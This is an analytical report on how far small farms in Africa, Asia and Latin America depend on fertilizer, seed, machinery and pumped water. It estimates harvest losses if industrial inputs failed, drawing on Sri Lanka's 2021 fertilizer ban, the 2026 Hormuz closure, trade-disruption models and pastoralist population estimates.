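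Many net buyers with a hectare or more could therefore probably grow their own food, but most of those with less than half a hectare could not. Even the larger farms would need time. A coffee grower would have to clear some of the trees, find maize seed and get through the months until the first harvest. Vietnamese farmers who switched in the 1990s could still buy food and fertilizer while they adjusted.

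### South and Southeast Asia

The surveys that Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik compared include three from Asia: Bangladesh (2000), Cambodia (1999) and Vietnam (1998). The staple is rice in Bangladesh, and the staples are rice and maize in the other two.

| Share of rural households | Bangladesh | Cambodia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the staple | 52 percent | 79 percent | 81 percent |
| Net sellers of the staple | 23 percent | 44 percent | 48 percent |
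| Spend over 30 percent of their budget on net purchases of the staple | 22 percent | 4 percent | 4 percent |

A household that sells more rice than it buys usually grows enough for itself, although some poor families sell rice and go hungry. Among households that grew rice, 44 percent were net sellers in Bangladesh, 56 percent in Cambodia and 59 percent in Vietnam. Some of the other growers must also have had enough, such as families that ate their whole harvest or sold rice early and bought it back later. So at least half of the rice-growing households in these countries probably grew enough, a somewhat higher share than in Africa.

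Bangladesh differs from the other two mainly because almost half of its rural households grew no rice. Thirteen percent produced no food at all, and many of the others without rice presumably had only a vegetable patch or a few hens. These figures are consistent with a countryside with many landless labourers, although they do not measure landlessness directly, since a family may own land and rent it out, or rent land and grow rice on it. Rural net buyers in Bangladesh earned 43 percent of their income from wages, including 18 percent from farm work. In Cambodia and Vietnam, wages supplied about a fifth of net buyers' income, and less than half of that came from farm work.

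A landless labourer may work in a rice field every day and still have no harvest of their own. If cash wages stopped, the labourer's family would depend on the landowner continuing to pay in rice, or on neighbours sharing theirs.

Nepal's agricultural census asks farmers about this more directly. Nepal Outlook reports that farmers on 60 percent of holdings said their own produce was insufficient, rising to 75 percent in the mountainous province of Karnali. New Business Age's *Call for a New Roadmap for Agriculture Sector* puts the share of farm households that cannot feed themselves all year at 55 percent, but also reports that 45 percent of the population struggles to do so. The census wording adds to the uncertainty. The main question on the National Statistics Office's list is whether income from agriculture was sufficient to feed the household, followed by the months in which food was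 short. A family that sells vegetables and buys all its rice could truthfully answer yes. The figures suggest that about half of farm households have enough food, but they do not show how many grow it themselves.

None of these surveys covers India or China, which have more than half of the world's farms, so any world total is partly a guess. If 40 percent of the 413 million people on small farms in sub-Saharan Africa live in households that grow enough food for themselves, that is about 165 million people. If half of the people on small farms everywhere else do, they add about 810 million, for a total of just under one billion. Assuming 30 percent for India and China instead of 50 would lower the total by about 200 million, and assuming 70 percent would raise it by the same amount.

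That billion is an estimate for normal years, with whatever fertilizer, seed and pumps the farmers now use.

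## Fertilizer, seed, fuel and machinery on small farms by region

Even very small farms can depend heavily on factory-made inputs. Nearly all farms in China are small, yet the country used 394 kilograms of fertilizer nutrients per hectare of arable land in 2023, three times as much as the United States, according to FAO data in the country ranking *Fertilizer use*. Uganda used 3 kilograms per hectare. If the inputs stopped, losses would therefore vary widely among the billion or so people who grow enough for themselves in normal years.

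In the table below, the fertilizer column gives national averages, while the other columns mostly describe usual practice.

| Region | Fertilizer nutrients, 2023 (kg per hectare of arable land) | Seed for staple crops | Power for fieldwork | Water for crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Malawi 87, Kenya 51, Ghana 29, DR Congo 3 | Mostly saved, or bought as grain at local markets; hybrids mainly for maize | Mostly hoes; oxen in Ethiopia and the Sahel | Rain; small farms in six countries irrigate about 2 percent of their land |
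| India | 199 | Rice and wheat that farmers can save; hybrid maize | Tractors, often hired; bullocks on some farms | Wells serve more than half of irrigated land, nearly all with pumps |
| China | 394 | Hybrid maize and much hybrid rice; wheat that farmers can save | Small tractors and hired machines | Canals in the south, many pumped wells in the north |
| Southeast Asia | Vietnam 420, Thailand 287, Cambodia 51, Myanmar 25 | Mostly rice that farmers can save; hybrid maize | Two-wheeled tractors and hired harvesters | Rain and canals, with small pumps in the deltas |
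| Latin America | Brazil 344, Guatemala 197, Mexico 94, Bolivia 9 | Saved local maize in many highlands; hybrids on commercial farms | Hand tools and animals on hillsides, tractors on flat land | Mostly rain on small farms |

National averages can mislead about small farms. Brazil's average includes huge soybean estates, while a family growing beans on a hillside may use no fertilizer. Malaysia's figure of 2,926 kilograms per hectare of arable land is inflated because it includes fertilizer spread on oil palms but excludes the land they grow on, which is classed as permanent cropland. Krishak Jagat's *Global Fertilizer use rose by 40 percent since 2000* gives FAO averages for all cropland, which avoid this problem: 180 kilograms per hectare in Asia in 2019, 135 in the Americas and 26 in Africa. China's average must describe small farms fairly well, because few farms there are large.

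### Fertilizer

Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa apply about 15 to 20 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, according to the fertilizer research and development organisation IFDC (2025). That is less nitrogen than one 50-kilogram bag of urea contains. But fertilizer use differs greatly between neighbouring countries, according to national surveys of 22,565 farm households conducted between 2010 and 2012.

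| Country | Farm households using synthetic fertilizer, 2010–12 | Nutrients per hectare in the surveys, 2010–12 | Nutrients per hectare in FAO data, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 77 percent | 56 kg | 87 kg |
| Ethiopia | 56 percent | 25 kg | 45 kg |
| Nigeria | 41 percent | 64 kg | 4 kg |
| Niger | 17 percent | 2 kg | 1 kg |
| Tanzania | 17 percent | 8 kg | 21 kg |
| Uganda | 3 percent | 1 kg | 3 kg |

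Fertilizer use was highest in the three countries whose governments held down the price. Subsidies can make very poor farmers depend on manufactured fertilizer without making their farms productive. In Malawi, for example, productivity on small farms fell by 3.5 percent a year in surveys held between 2008 and 2019, according to *Crop yields fail to rise in smallholder farming systems in sub-Saharan Africa* (Wollburg, Bentze and colleagues, 2024). Subsidies also cannot replace missing supplies. Ghana's system relies on subsidies and Kenya's more on private dealers, but both depend on imports, according to APNI's *Africa’s Resilience to Fertilizer Crises and Global Shocks*.

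The FAO's figure for Nigeria, an average of 4 kilograms of nutrients per hectare, is hard to believe. The National Bureau of Statistics' *General Household Survey* found that farmers used synthetic fertilizer on 30.6 percent of their plots in 2023/24. If those plots covered the same share of the land, the FAO average would mean only about 14 kilograms of nutrients per fertilized hectare, a little over half a bag of urea. National statistics probably miss much of what farmers buy. Even so, fertilizer use has fallen since 2018/19, most sharply on rice.

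Amankwah, Ambel and colleagues (2025), in *Smallholder farming, fertilizer use, and the polycrisis period*, followed more than 16,000 farm households in six African countries from 2018 to 2024. The share using fertilizer stayed fairly stable, but 47 percent of farmers could not get as much as they wanted, mainly because of the cost. On average, these farmers used less than half the amount they wanted. In Ethiopia, the price of fertilizer more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, but Food Security Portal's *Grappling with compounding crises in domestic fertilizer markets in Africa* reports that farmers used no less than before, possibly because food prices had also risen. They presumably also believed that their harvests depended on it.

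All these farmers could still find some fertilizer to buy. That was also true after the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026. The closure put about a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer trade at risk and helped double the price of urea. IFDC's *Fertilizer Policies Matter as Much as Fertilizer Supplies* (2026) warns that such shocks take many months to reach food markets, because they affect planting first and then the harvest.

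If fertilizer disappeared, the first crop without it would mainly lack nitrogen, because rain washes much of it out of the soil and some escapes into the air. In the most recent decade, harvests removed only 54 percent as much nitrogen as the world's cropland received, according to FAO's *Cropland nutrient balance*. Phosphorus lasts longer because it binds to soil particles, and crops can draw on it for years. A heavily fertilized Chinese field could therefore run short of nitrogen in the first season without fertilizer and still have enough phosphorus for several more. The second season would usually be worse than the first, because the first crop would have taken up some of the remaining nutrients. A Ugandan farmer who has never used fertilizer would lose nothing, although the harvest may already be small for lack of it.

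### Seed

Malawi uses a lot of fertilizer, but African farmers depend little on companies for seed. *Seed systems smallholder farmers use* (McGuire and Sperling, 2016) traced the seed planted by farmers in Haiti and five African countries, covering 40 crops. Ninety percent of it came from informal sources. About half of all the seed was grain from local markets, a third came from the farmers' own stores, and less than a tenth came from neighbours and relatives. Farm-supply shops provided 2 percent. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we shouldn't ignore Africa's informal seed systems* (2016), these shops are in towns, stock few crops besides maize and vegetables, and suit farmers who can afford large packets.

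Only about two-fifths of this seed was saved seed. Farmers can get the market grain without a factory, but they need a working market nearby. It is somewhat reassuring that farmers in Zimbabwe often bartered for seed instead of paying cash when the country's currency was collapsing.

More recent surveys show the same pattern for some crops. Among 1,492 households growing sorghum in Tanzania, 84 percent relied on informal seed and only 5 percent used formal sources alone, according to *Navigating formal, informal, and integrated seed systems*. Shops matter more in Ghana, where 51 percent of farmers use them, according to Agroberichten Buitenland's *Why Ghana's farmers still save their own seeds* (2026). This is consistent with the 2 percent figure, which measures the quantity of seed rather than the number of customers. When their preferred seed is out of stock, 79 percent of Ghanaian farmers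 use saved seed instead.

Maize is the main exception. In the surveys of 2010 to 2012, the share of maize growers who had bought new seed that season ranged from 24 percent in Nigeria to 41 percent in Ethiopia. More than half of Malawi's maize growers planted improved varieties. Some were hybrids, which produce a weaker crop when farmers replant their grain.

To make a hybrid, a breeder crosses two inbred lines, each of which yields poorly by itself. Suppose one line carries two copies of version A of a gene and the other carries two copies of version a. Every hybrid seed then gets one of each, written Aa. The same happens at thousands of genes, and plants with such mixed pairs grow more vigorously. But maize pollen blows around the field, so when the hybrid plants pollinate each other, only half of their offspring are Aa at any given gene. A quarter are AA and a quarter are aa. In the simplest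 version of the theory, the replanted crop loses half of the hybrid's advantage over its parents:

replanted yield = parents' average + ½ × (hybrid yield − parents' average)

If a hybrid yields 3,000 kilograms per hectare and its inbred parents would yield 1,000, grain saved from the hybrid and replanted yields 2,000, a loss of one-third. Most of the loss comes in the first season of replanting, because about half of the plants remain Aa in later generations if the field is large and pollination is random. A hybrid bred from four unrelated inbred lines loses only a quarter of its advantage over those lines.

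Rice and wheat mostly pollinate themselves. Ordinary varieties are already inbred, so each crop closely resembles the last, and farmers can save the seed for years if they keep it dry and free of weevils. Hybrid rice, which China grows on a large scale, gets weaker for several seasons when replanted, because self-pollination halves the share of gene pairs with two different versions each time. Cassava and sweet potato are the easiest crops to replant, since farmers grow them from cuttings of the previous crop.

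Losing the seed companies would hardly affect farmers of sorghum, cassava or ordinary rice in the first two seasons. Farmers of hybrid maize would lose part of their harvest in the first season without new seed, on top of any loss from lack of fertilizer. Moersdorf and colleagues left improved seed out of their model because they had no suitable global data, so they probably underestimate the fall in yields.

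### Hoes, oxen and tractors

Most African farmers prepare their land by hand. According to one estimate from 2011, farmers work 80 percent of the region's cultivated land with hand tools, 15 percent with animals and 5 percent with tractors. Ownership figures understate how many farmers use machines. Only 0.2 percent of Nigerian households own a tractor, but Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics found that farmers used machines on 8.7 percent of plots and draught animals on 17.4 percent. Many of the farmers who use machines must hire or borrow them. In India and Southeast Asia, too, a family with half a hectare has little reason to own a tractor when a contractor can plough the field in an hour or two.

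Families that hire a contractor to plough would be affected by a fuel shortage as soon as the contractor stopped coming, even if diesel remained elsewhere. Digging a hectare with hoes takes one person roughly two months, while a pair of oxen can plough it in less than a week. A family with half a hectare could manage by hand if it started early and had hoes and healthy adults, but one with two hectares would probably leave some land unplanted in the first season, or plant late and miss part of the rains.

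Hired workers could replace some of the machines, and Nigerian farmers already hire labour on 76 percent of their plots. But without a working currency, farmers would have to pay workers in food, and food stores are often low at planting time.

Oxen would be a better substitute for tractors, but a village cannot breed them quickly. A cow carries a calf for about nine months, and the calf needs around three years to become a useful plough animal. A hypothetical village with 40 breeding cows might get 20 calves a year, if each cow calved every second year. Half would be male, and if two of those died young, the remaining eight would make four pairs of oxen. The first pairs would be ready almost four years after breeding began, and the village would have 20 pairs after about eight years. It could plough with cows sooner, but they would produce less milk and fewer calves.

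The same calculation applies to a village that loses its oxen to drought or disease, or eats them in a hungry year. A plough usually needs two animals, and in Ethiopia in 2011/12, 65 percent of farm households used one ox of their own or none. About 70 percent of those households rented or borrowed another ox or used a different animal, so the death of one ox can affect several families.

Indian and Chinese farmers have replaced most of their draught animals with engines over the past half-century. India still has many cattle, so some villages could start training young males immediately, but they would also need yokes, ploughs and people who know how to use them. Many farmers would have to work by hand for the first two seasons.

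### Pumps and canals

African small farms would lose little if pumps failed, because few of them irrigate. In the surveys of 2010 to 2012, about 5 percent of farm households irrigated any land in the main season, and in Nigeria's latest survey 1.7 percent of plots have irrigation. Asia, by contrast, has 71 percent of the world's irrigated land, according to Miller Magazine's *Global grain output under pressure, trade dependence deepens*.

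Water from a river, reservoir or village tank can flow down canals without power. Farmers can open many of the smaller gates by hand, so the first season could be close to normal. By the second, silt and weeds may have blocked some channels, and villages upstream may have taken more than their share. Large canal systems also have pumping stations and powered gates, which can fail in the first hour without power.

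Grid-powered groundwater pumps would stop when the grid fails, and diesel pumps would run only until the fuel runs out. Solar pumps could keep working for years, although an electromagnetic pulse might destroy their electronics. How much of the pumping people and animals could do instead depends mainly on the depth of the water.

Take half a hectare of dry-season rice that needs 8 millimetres of water a day. That comes to 40 cubic metres, which weigh 40 tonnes. Lifting them 10 metres takes:

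40,000 kg × 9.8 × 10 m ≈ 3.9 million joules ≈ 1.1 kilowatt-hours

A person can deliver about 0.6 kilowatt-hours in eight hours of steady work. If the pump wastes half of that, the field needs nearly four people pumping eight hours a day. If the water is 50 metres down, it needs 18. A family with a shallow well could save a vegetable plot or a small patch of grain, but a family with a deep well would lose almost all of its irrigated crop.

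Small farms that irrigate with electric pumps would suffer most of the damage in the first season. If the power failed in the middle of the dry season, the standing crop could die within weeks, after the family had already used its seed and fertilizer. In the second season, these farms would plant only with the rains, so land that had given two harvests a year would give one.

### Weedkiller, flour mills, bags and salt

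Farmers in Nigeria use herbicides on 32.6 percent of plots, slightly more than the share that receives synthetic fertilizer. In the North Central zone, they use them on 55.3 percent. Without herbicides, families would have to weed by hand from the first season, when much of the other fieldwork also has to be done. Insecticides are harder to replace. Farmers can pick off some pests and change what they plant, but an outbreak in an unprotected field can destroy a crop in either season.

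Farms that use no chemicals on their growing crops may still need them to protect stored crops. Only 3 percent of Ugandan farm households used synthetic fertilizer in 2010/11, yet 63 percent of maize growers sprayed or smoked their stored crop. Without industrial supplies the sprays would run out, but farmers could still use smoke or mix ash with their grain, as some already do. The woven plastic bags many families keep grain in last a few seasons. Clay pots, baskets and raised granaries can replace them, though a village would need time to make enough.

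A household with the food needs of 4.5 adult men would eat about 3 kilograms of maize a day if it ate nothing else. A small electric or diesel mill grinds that much in minutes, while pounding it by hand can take an hour or more. Households would face this work every day as soon as their local mill lost power or fuel. Boiling the grain whole avoids the pounding but uses more firewood.

Hand tools would outlast all of these. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics found that 88 percent of households own a cutlass, a long knife for clearing land. Salt would run out sooner in places far from the sea or a salt deposit. At five grams per person a day, a family of six uses about 11 kilograms a year, nearly all of it bought. People can live on much less, but they also use salt to preserve fish and meat. Where diets contain little iodine, losing iodized salt would cause goitre and harm unborn children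 over the following years.

### India and China

India and China have more than half of the world's farms, and their farmers use far more fertilizer and pumped water than most African farmers do. If half the people on small farms there grow enough for themselves, they number about 515 million, compared with about 165 million in sub-Saharan Africa. So roughly half of the billion people who now feed themselves live in two countries where industry supports much of the harvest. Asia used 56 percent of the world's synthetic fertilizer in 2023, and Africa used 4 percent, Miller Magazine reports.

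Some of these families could still feed themselves without fertilizer, even though they use a lot of it. A hypothetical Chinese family of three that harvests 2,400 kilograms of wheat needs about 650 for itself. It could lose half of its harvest and still have almost twice what it needs, provided that nobody took the surplus. The hypothetical Malawian family used much less fertilizer but had almost no surplus, so it would fall short after losing 40 percent of its harvest.

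Many Indian families face both risks because they have a small plot and a deep well. If such a family gets half its grain from a dry-season crop, it could lose that half within weeks of a blackout. It would then have to live on its monsoon crop, which would be smaller than usual once the fertilizer was gone.

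## What harvests remain when the inputs stop

Moersdorf and colleagues made the first detailed map of how far harvests might fall if electricity and industry failed worldwide. It covers maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. It leaves out cassava, millet, sorghum and potatoes, which feed many subsistence farmers.

### How the model works

The map divides the world into squares about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each crop, the researchers compared the yield in each square around 2010 with the local climate and soil, and with four things that farmers control: nitrogen from fertilizer and manure, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Because no global map shows where farmers use tractors, they used a map of ploughing methods and assumed that farms that plough by machine also sow and harvest by machine.

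They then fitted a formula that predicts yield from the other data:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

Statisticians call this a gamma regression with a log link. The gamma distribution suits yields because they cannot be negative and most squares have modest yields while a few have very high ones. With the log link, each input multiplies the yield instead of adding a fixed number of kilograms. If losing irrigation left 60 percent of a crop and losing machinery left 70 percent, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent.

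The researchers fitted the formula to 80 percent of the squares and tested it on the rest. It performed reasonably well, best for maize and worst for soybeans. The most important input differs by crop. Going from the highest level of irrigation to none cuts maize yields by 40 percent, losing all nitrogen cuts wheat yields by 45 percent, and losing machinery cuts soybean yields by 36 percent. Implausibly, rice yields rise by more than 10 percent when farmers stop using pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues suspect this is because the maps of rice and pesticides are misaligned.

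### Losses in the first year and after

In the first year of the scenario, powered irrigation has stopped but machinery still runs. From the second year, no industrial inputs are left. The researchers set first-year fertilizer at about 12 percent of normal use by dividing a forecast surplus of 14.5 million tonnes of nitrogen by the 118.8 million tonnes that farmers were expected to use. They also assumed that people would eat most of their livestock and keep one draught animal for every five hectares. Manure from these animals would supply about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and would be the only source of nitrogen once the fertilizer was gone.

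| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30 percent | 48 percent |
| Rice | 32 percent | 35 percent |
| Wheat | 37 percent | 48 percent |
| Soybeans | 15 percent | 42 percent |

Most of the fertilizer and all the powered irrigation are already gone in the first year, so the further loss in the second year comes mainly from losing machinery. This helps explain why losses differ between continents. Average losses over the two phases are about 26 percent in Africa, where few farmers use tractors, and about 32 percent in Asia, with little difference between the phases on either continent. Losses rise from about 25 to 44 percent in Europe and South America, and from about 30 to almost 48 percent in North America and Oceania. They reach 75 percent in parts of central Europe.

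These averages give more weight to squares that produce more food. Africa's 26 percent therefore depends heavily on its most productive areas, such as the irrigated Nile valley and the commercial maize farms of South Africa. A village that grows millet with hoes has little effect on the figure.

An earlier estimate was worse. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, about 60 percent below today's.

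### How well it describes small farms

The model fits worst where yields are already very low, which is where many subsistence farmers live, and it tends to overestimate yields there. This affects the estimated loss, because Moersdorf and colleagues calculate it by comparing the predicted yield without inputs to today's actual yield.

Suppose that farmers in one square harvest 800 kilograms of maize per hectare. The model predicts 1,300 kilograms with their present inputs and 1,000 without them, a loss of 23 percent. But the calculation compares the predicted 1,000 kilograms with the actual 800, so it shows a gain of 25 percent. The researchers considered gains after such a catastrophe unrealistic and changed them all to zero. This raises the average loss, but it still counts this square's loss as zero instead of 23 percent.

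The shape of the formula also hides losses on farms that use a little fertilizer. In real fields, the first kilograms of nitrogen usually raise the yield most and later ones add less. In the formula, every extra kilogram raises the yield by the same percentage. If removing 300 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare cut a crop by 45 percent, removing 58 kilograms would cut it by only 11 percent:

1 − 0.55^(58 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.11

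The invented Malawian family's two bags of urea supply about 58 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. If each kilogram of nitrogen adds 8 kilograms of maize, a modest response, the family would lose 460 of its 1,500 kilograms per hectare without the urea, or 31 percent. Losing its hybrid seed as well would bring the total loss to the 40 percent assumed earlier.

The data also represent Africa poorly, because many African squares had no information on pesticides or machinery and the researchers had to leave them out when they fitted the formula. The 8 kilograms of nitrogen from manure is more than some African fields receive now. A farmer who owns no cattle, or who lives where tsetse flies kill them, would not have that manure.

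Because the regression leaves out crop varieties, its predicted losses only partly reflect the loss of hybrid seed. Places that use a lot of fertilizer and machinery also tend to have better seed, and the regression cannot separate these effects, so its figures for the other inputs probably include some of the benefit of good seed. The machinery result suggests this, since tractors mainly save labour and it is hard to see why they would raise soybean yield per hectare by more than half. The predicted losses are therefore probably too small for hybrid maize, but this is less certain for crops whose seed farmers already save.

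First-year losses would also be larger without trucks, which the researchers assume keep running. If the trucks stopped in the first month, a farm far from a fuel depot would face second-year conditions immediately. Transport matters less once the stocks are gone, though farmers would still need hoes, ploughs and seed, which the researchers assume they get.

The model predicts yield per hectare, not how many hectares farmers could plant. If yields fell by 48 percent and a fifth of the land went unplanted for lack of tractors, the harvest would fall by about 58 percent (0.52 × 0.8 ≈ 0.42).

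Some omissions make the predicted losses too large. The model doesn't account for farmers planting more beans, weeding by hand, rotating their crops or using human waste as fertilizer, all of which they could do. It also compares today's industrial farms with places that have used few inputs for decades, but yields on heavily fertilized land might take several years to fall that low.

The 26 percent loss for Africa is therefore a poor guide to what any particular family would lose. A Ugandan farmer who buys nothing would lose less, and a Malawian farmer who depends on two bags of urea would lose more.

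### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

No country has lost all its industrial inputs at once, but Sri Lanka came close to losing two of them in the spring of 2021, when its government banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides with almost no notice. The government wanted to save foreign currency and make the country's farming organic. It lifted most of the ban in November, after many farmers had planted the main rice crop.

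The first harvest after the ban was normal, at about 2.1 million tonnes of unmilled rice, because farmers and dealers still had fertilizer in stock. The main crop, harvested in early 2022, fell by more than a third, from 3.1 million tonnes a year earlier to about 1.9 million, on roughly the same area of land.

In the model, rice yields fall by 32 percent in the first year, when farmers lose powered irrigation and most of their fertilizer and pesticides. Sri Lankan farmers lost slightly more of their crop, even though they still had tractors, canals and their usual seed, and received some fertilizer late in the season. The comparison covers only one country and one crop, and the confusion that followed the ban probably also reduced the harvest. Even so, it suggests that the model underestimates rice losses, as one would expect if it wrongly includes a gain from giving up pesticides.

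The ban also showed how hard it is to replace fertilizer quickly. A hectare of rice that gets 100 kilograms of nitrogen from urea would need nearly seven tonnes of compost containing 1.5 percent nitrogen, or five million tonnes for about 750,000 hectares. Compost also releases its nitrogen slowly, so even seven tonnes would supply less nitrogen than the urea in the first season.

Sri Lanka was able to make up part of the shortfall by importing rice, mainly from India, because farmers elsewhere were having an ordinary year.

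### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz after war with Iran broke out in February 2026 reduced fertilizer supplies far less than Sri Lanka's ban did, but it affected farmers in many more countries. From January to April, world fertilizer trade was 20 to 25 percent lower than a year earlier, according to FAO figures in IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #30* (2026). By September, exports of nitrogen and phosphate fertilizer were down by only about 9 percent, because suppliers outside the Gulf had made up part of the loss. Both declines are much smaller than the 88 percent cut in the model's first year.

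Nitrogen prices have also recovered, but phosphate prices have not. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #36* (2026) puts the world price of urea at 472 dollars a tonne in February and 408 in September. Diammonium phosphate rose from 627 to 801 dollars over the same months. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) attributes the high price of phosphate to a shortage of sulfur, which factories need to make phosphate fertilizer. FAO found that fertilizer was least affordable, relative to crop prices, between April and June.

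#### Fertilizer use and planting

In a survey of countries that belong to the Agricultural Market Information System, which monitors world food markets, most respondents described the problem as higher fertilizer prices more than a physical shortage. Farmers who had bought early generally had enough, while those who had waited for prices to drop paid more. Some prioritized nitrogen and cut back on phosphate and potash, which could reduce yields in later years.

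Most evidence from small farms comes from interviews and market reports, not measured harvests. IFDC summarizes a study of Ghana, Kenya and Morocco in which farmers said they had applied less fertilizer, delayed buying it, changed what they grew, or planted less land.

By November, conditions varied widely between neighbouring countries, as IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #41* (2026) shows:

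- **Kenya** had imported 12 percent more fertilizer by October than it normally uses in a year, and the government had cut the subsidized price by a fifth.
- **Tanzania** had enough fertilizer, but imported urea cost over 67 percent more than in the previous season. Subsidies covered about a third of the price.
- **Malawi** had nearly 188,000 tonnes on its books in October, but only about 48,000 tonnes were in the country. The rest was in foreign ports or at sea, held up by shortages of foreign currency, fuel and trucks. Some farming areas were short of both fertilizer and seed.

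In Malawi, an unsubsidized bag of urea cost 150,000 kwacha in February and about 210,000 in October. If the invented family could spend only what two bags cost in February, it could buy 71 kilograms at the October price instead of 100. At 8 kilograms of maize for each kilogram of nitrogen, it would harvest about 105 kilograms less. Its food energy would drop from 2,630 to about 2,400 kilocalories a day per adult man, just below the requirement, so the price rise alone would end its food self-sufficiency even with fertilizer still on sale.

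#### Harvests

World harvests have held up so far. In December, FAO forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 percent less than in 2025. Its late May forecast was slightly lower, at 2,982 million tonnes (MercoPress, *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline*, 2026). FAO expects world cereal stocks to rise, although much of the increase is wheat that Russia and Ukraine are having trouble exporting.

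It is too early to conclude that the shock did little harm. Many farmers in the northern hemisphere had bought fertilizer before the strait closed. Farmers in southern Africa plant late in the year and harvest from about April, so the effect on their maize will show only in 2027. FAO expects South Africa's maize area to shrink by about 10 percent. World rice production is also heading for its first fall in four seasons, which FAO blames on lower farm profits and El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in much of the tropics. El Niño will also make it hard to tell how much of any poor harvest in 2027 was due to missing fertilizer.

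In October, the UN official who oversees a proposed plan to move fertilizer through the Strait of Hormuz warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the United States and Iran agreed to the plan within weeks (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*).

#### Who was cushioned

Fertilizer prices hardly affected farmers who use almost none, such as most farming families in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Malawi's farmers were far more exposed, although their yields are also low.

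But a family that uses no fertilizer may still buy food. IFDC reports that world maize prices rose by about 14 percent between February and September, and wheat prices by 20 percent. A net food buyer with half a hectare of unfertilized cassava could therefore harvest as much as before and still eat less. In Somalia, all the main fertilizers were available in November, but farmers' purchasing power had fallen because fertilizer prices had risen and crop prices had not.

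### Losing imported food

In 2022, Sri Lanka could replace some of its lost harvest with imports, but during infrastructure loss every exporting country would be short of inputs at the same time. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much food trade would remain.

They started with the wheat, maize, rice and soybeans that countries traded in 2022, and traced shipments that pass through an intermediate country back to where the crop grew. They then reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, using the second-phase losses from Moersdorf and colleagues. If a country gets 60 percent of its wheat from a supplier whose yields fall by half and 40 percent from one whose yields fall by a quarter, its wheat imports fall by 40 percent:

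0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40

Most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. For wheat, the typical loss would be 20 to 30 percent, but some African and European countries would lose 40 to 60 percent. Russia's exports would fall less than those of the United States or Canada because its farmers use fewer inputs. Countries would mostly keep their current trading partners. One of the few exceptions for wheat is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose farmers use hardly any fertilizer.

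These results are not an independent check on the yield model, since they use its figures and two researchers worked on both. Jehn and colleagues describe them as the minimum change to expect, because they leave out export bans and the loss of fuel for ships. An export ban could make the loss much larger. If yields fell by 45 percent, a country that normally harvests 100 tonnes of grain, uses 60 and exports 40 would have 55 tonnes left. In Jehn and colleagues' model, it would export 22 tonnes and keep 33. A government that put its own people first would export nothing, because 55 tonnes is less than the 60 the country normally uses.

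An exporter could do better than that if much of the 60 tonnes had gone to cattle or ethanol. The United States, for example, could still have grain to ship if its people ate far less meat. Actual exports would depend on politics and, without fuel for ships, on how quickly people could fit them with sails.

A country that imports much of its food can run short even if its own yields fall only a little, while an exporter can have much larger yield losses and still have enough. The table compares two invented countries that each need 100 units of food a year. The first uses few inputs and imports half its food from the second, which uses many inputs and exports half its harvest.

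| | Low-input importer | High-input exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest now | 50 | 200 |
| Yield loss | 15 percent | 48 percent |
| Harvest after the loss | 42.5 | 104 |
| Food available if exports fall in line with yields | 68.5 | 52 |
| Food available if trade stops | 42.5 | 104 |

If trade stops, the exporter can still feed itself after losing almost half its harvest, while the importer has less than half of what it needs. An importing country could face this shortage even if its farmers had never used urea. The shortage would at first be worst in cities and among rural families who buy much of their grain. Families who grow all their own food would still have their harvest, if they could keep it.

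## Pastoralists and what they buy

Pastoralists make their living mainly from livestock grazed on open rangeland, so they have no fertilized crop to lose. Their animals turn grass and shrubs into food where the land is too dry, cold or steep for farming. This should help them if infrastructure fails, but most of them trade animals for grain, and many water their herds from motorized boreholes. *A case of benign neglect* (Johnsen, Niamir-Fuller et al., 2019) found estimates of the number of pastoralists ranging from 22 million to 500 million.

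### Where the numbers come from

The lowest estimate comes from TheWaterChannel's *The World of Pastoralists (Lest We Forget)*, which gives at least 17.3 million pastoralists in Africa, 3.4 million in western and southern Asia and about 2 million in Central Asia, for a total of 22.7 million. It probably leaves out all agropastoralists, who herd animals and also grow crops, and including them would raise the total sharply. Other narrow counts conflict with each other. African Forest Forum's *The forest livestock interface* gives about 40 million people worldwide who depend almost entirely on livestock, almost half of them in Africa, while Land Portal, a website on land rights, reports 41 million in sub-Saharan Africa alone.

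The most common figure, 200 million, probably goes back to FAO's *Livestock grazing systems & the environment*, from the late 1990s. It estimates that 100 million people in arid areas can make a living only by grazing livestock, "and probably a similar number in other zones", so half of the 200 million is little more than a guess.

In 2001, FAO put the number of pastoral households at about 20 million. *Why Herd Size Matters* repeats FAO's figures for pastoralists' share of the world's land and meat, but puts the number of households at 200 million. At six people per household, that would be 1.2 billion people. Somebody probably confused the number of households with the number of people.

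Rass, in *Policies and Strategies to Address the Vulnerability of Pastoralists in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2006), gave one of the few estimates of the number of pastoralists with a clear method, and called the earlier range of 100 to 200 million "highly speculative". Rass used a map of farming systems that classes land as arid grazing country if crops can grow for fewer than 60 days a year and fewer than 20 people live on each square kilometre. The map also shows grazing land in cool regions and tropical highlands. Rass added up the people in all these areas, except in countries where ranching dominates, and got 120 million, of whom 50 million were in sub-Saharan Africa. FAO's 20 million households would also make 120 million people at six per household.

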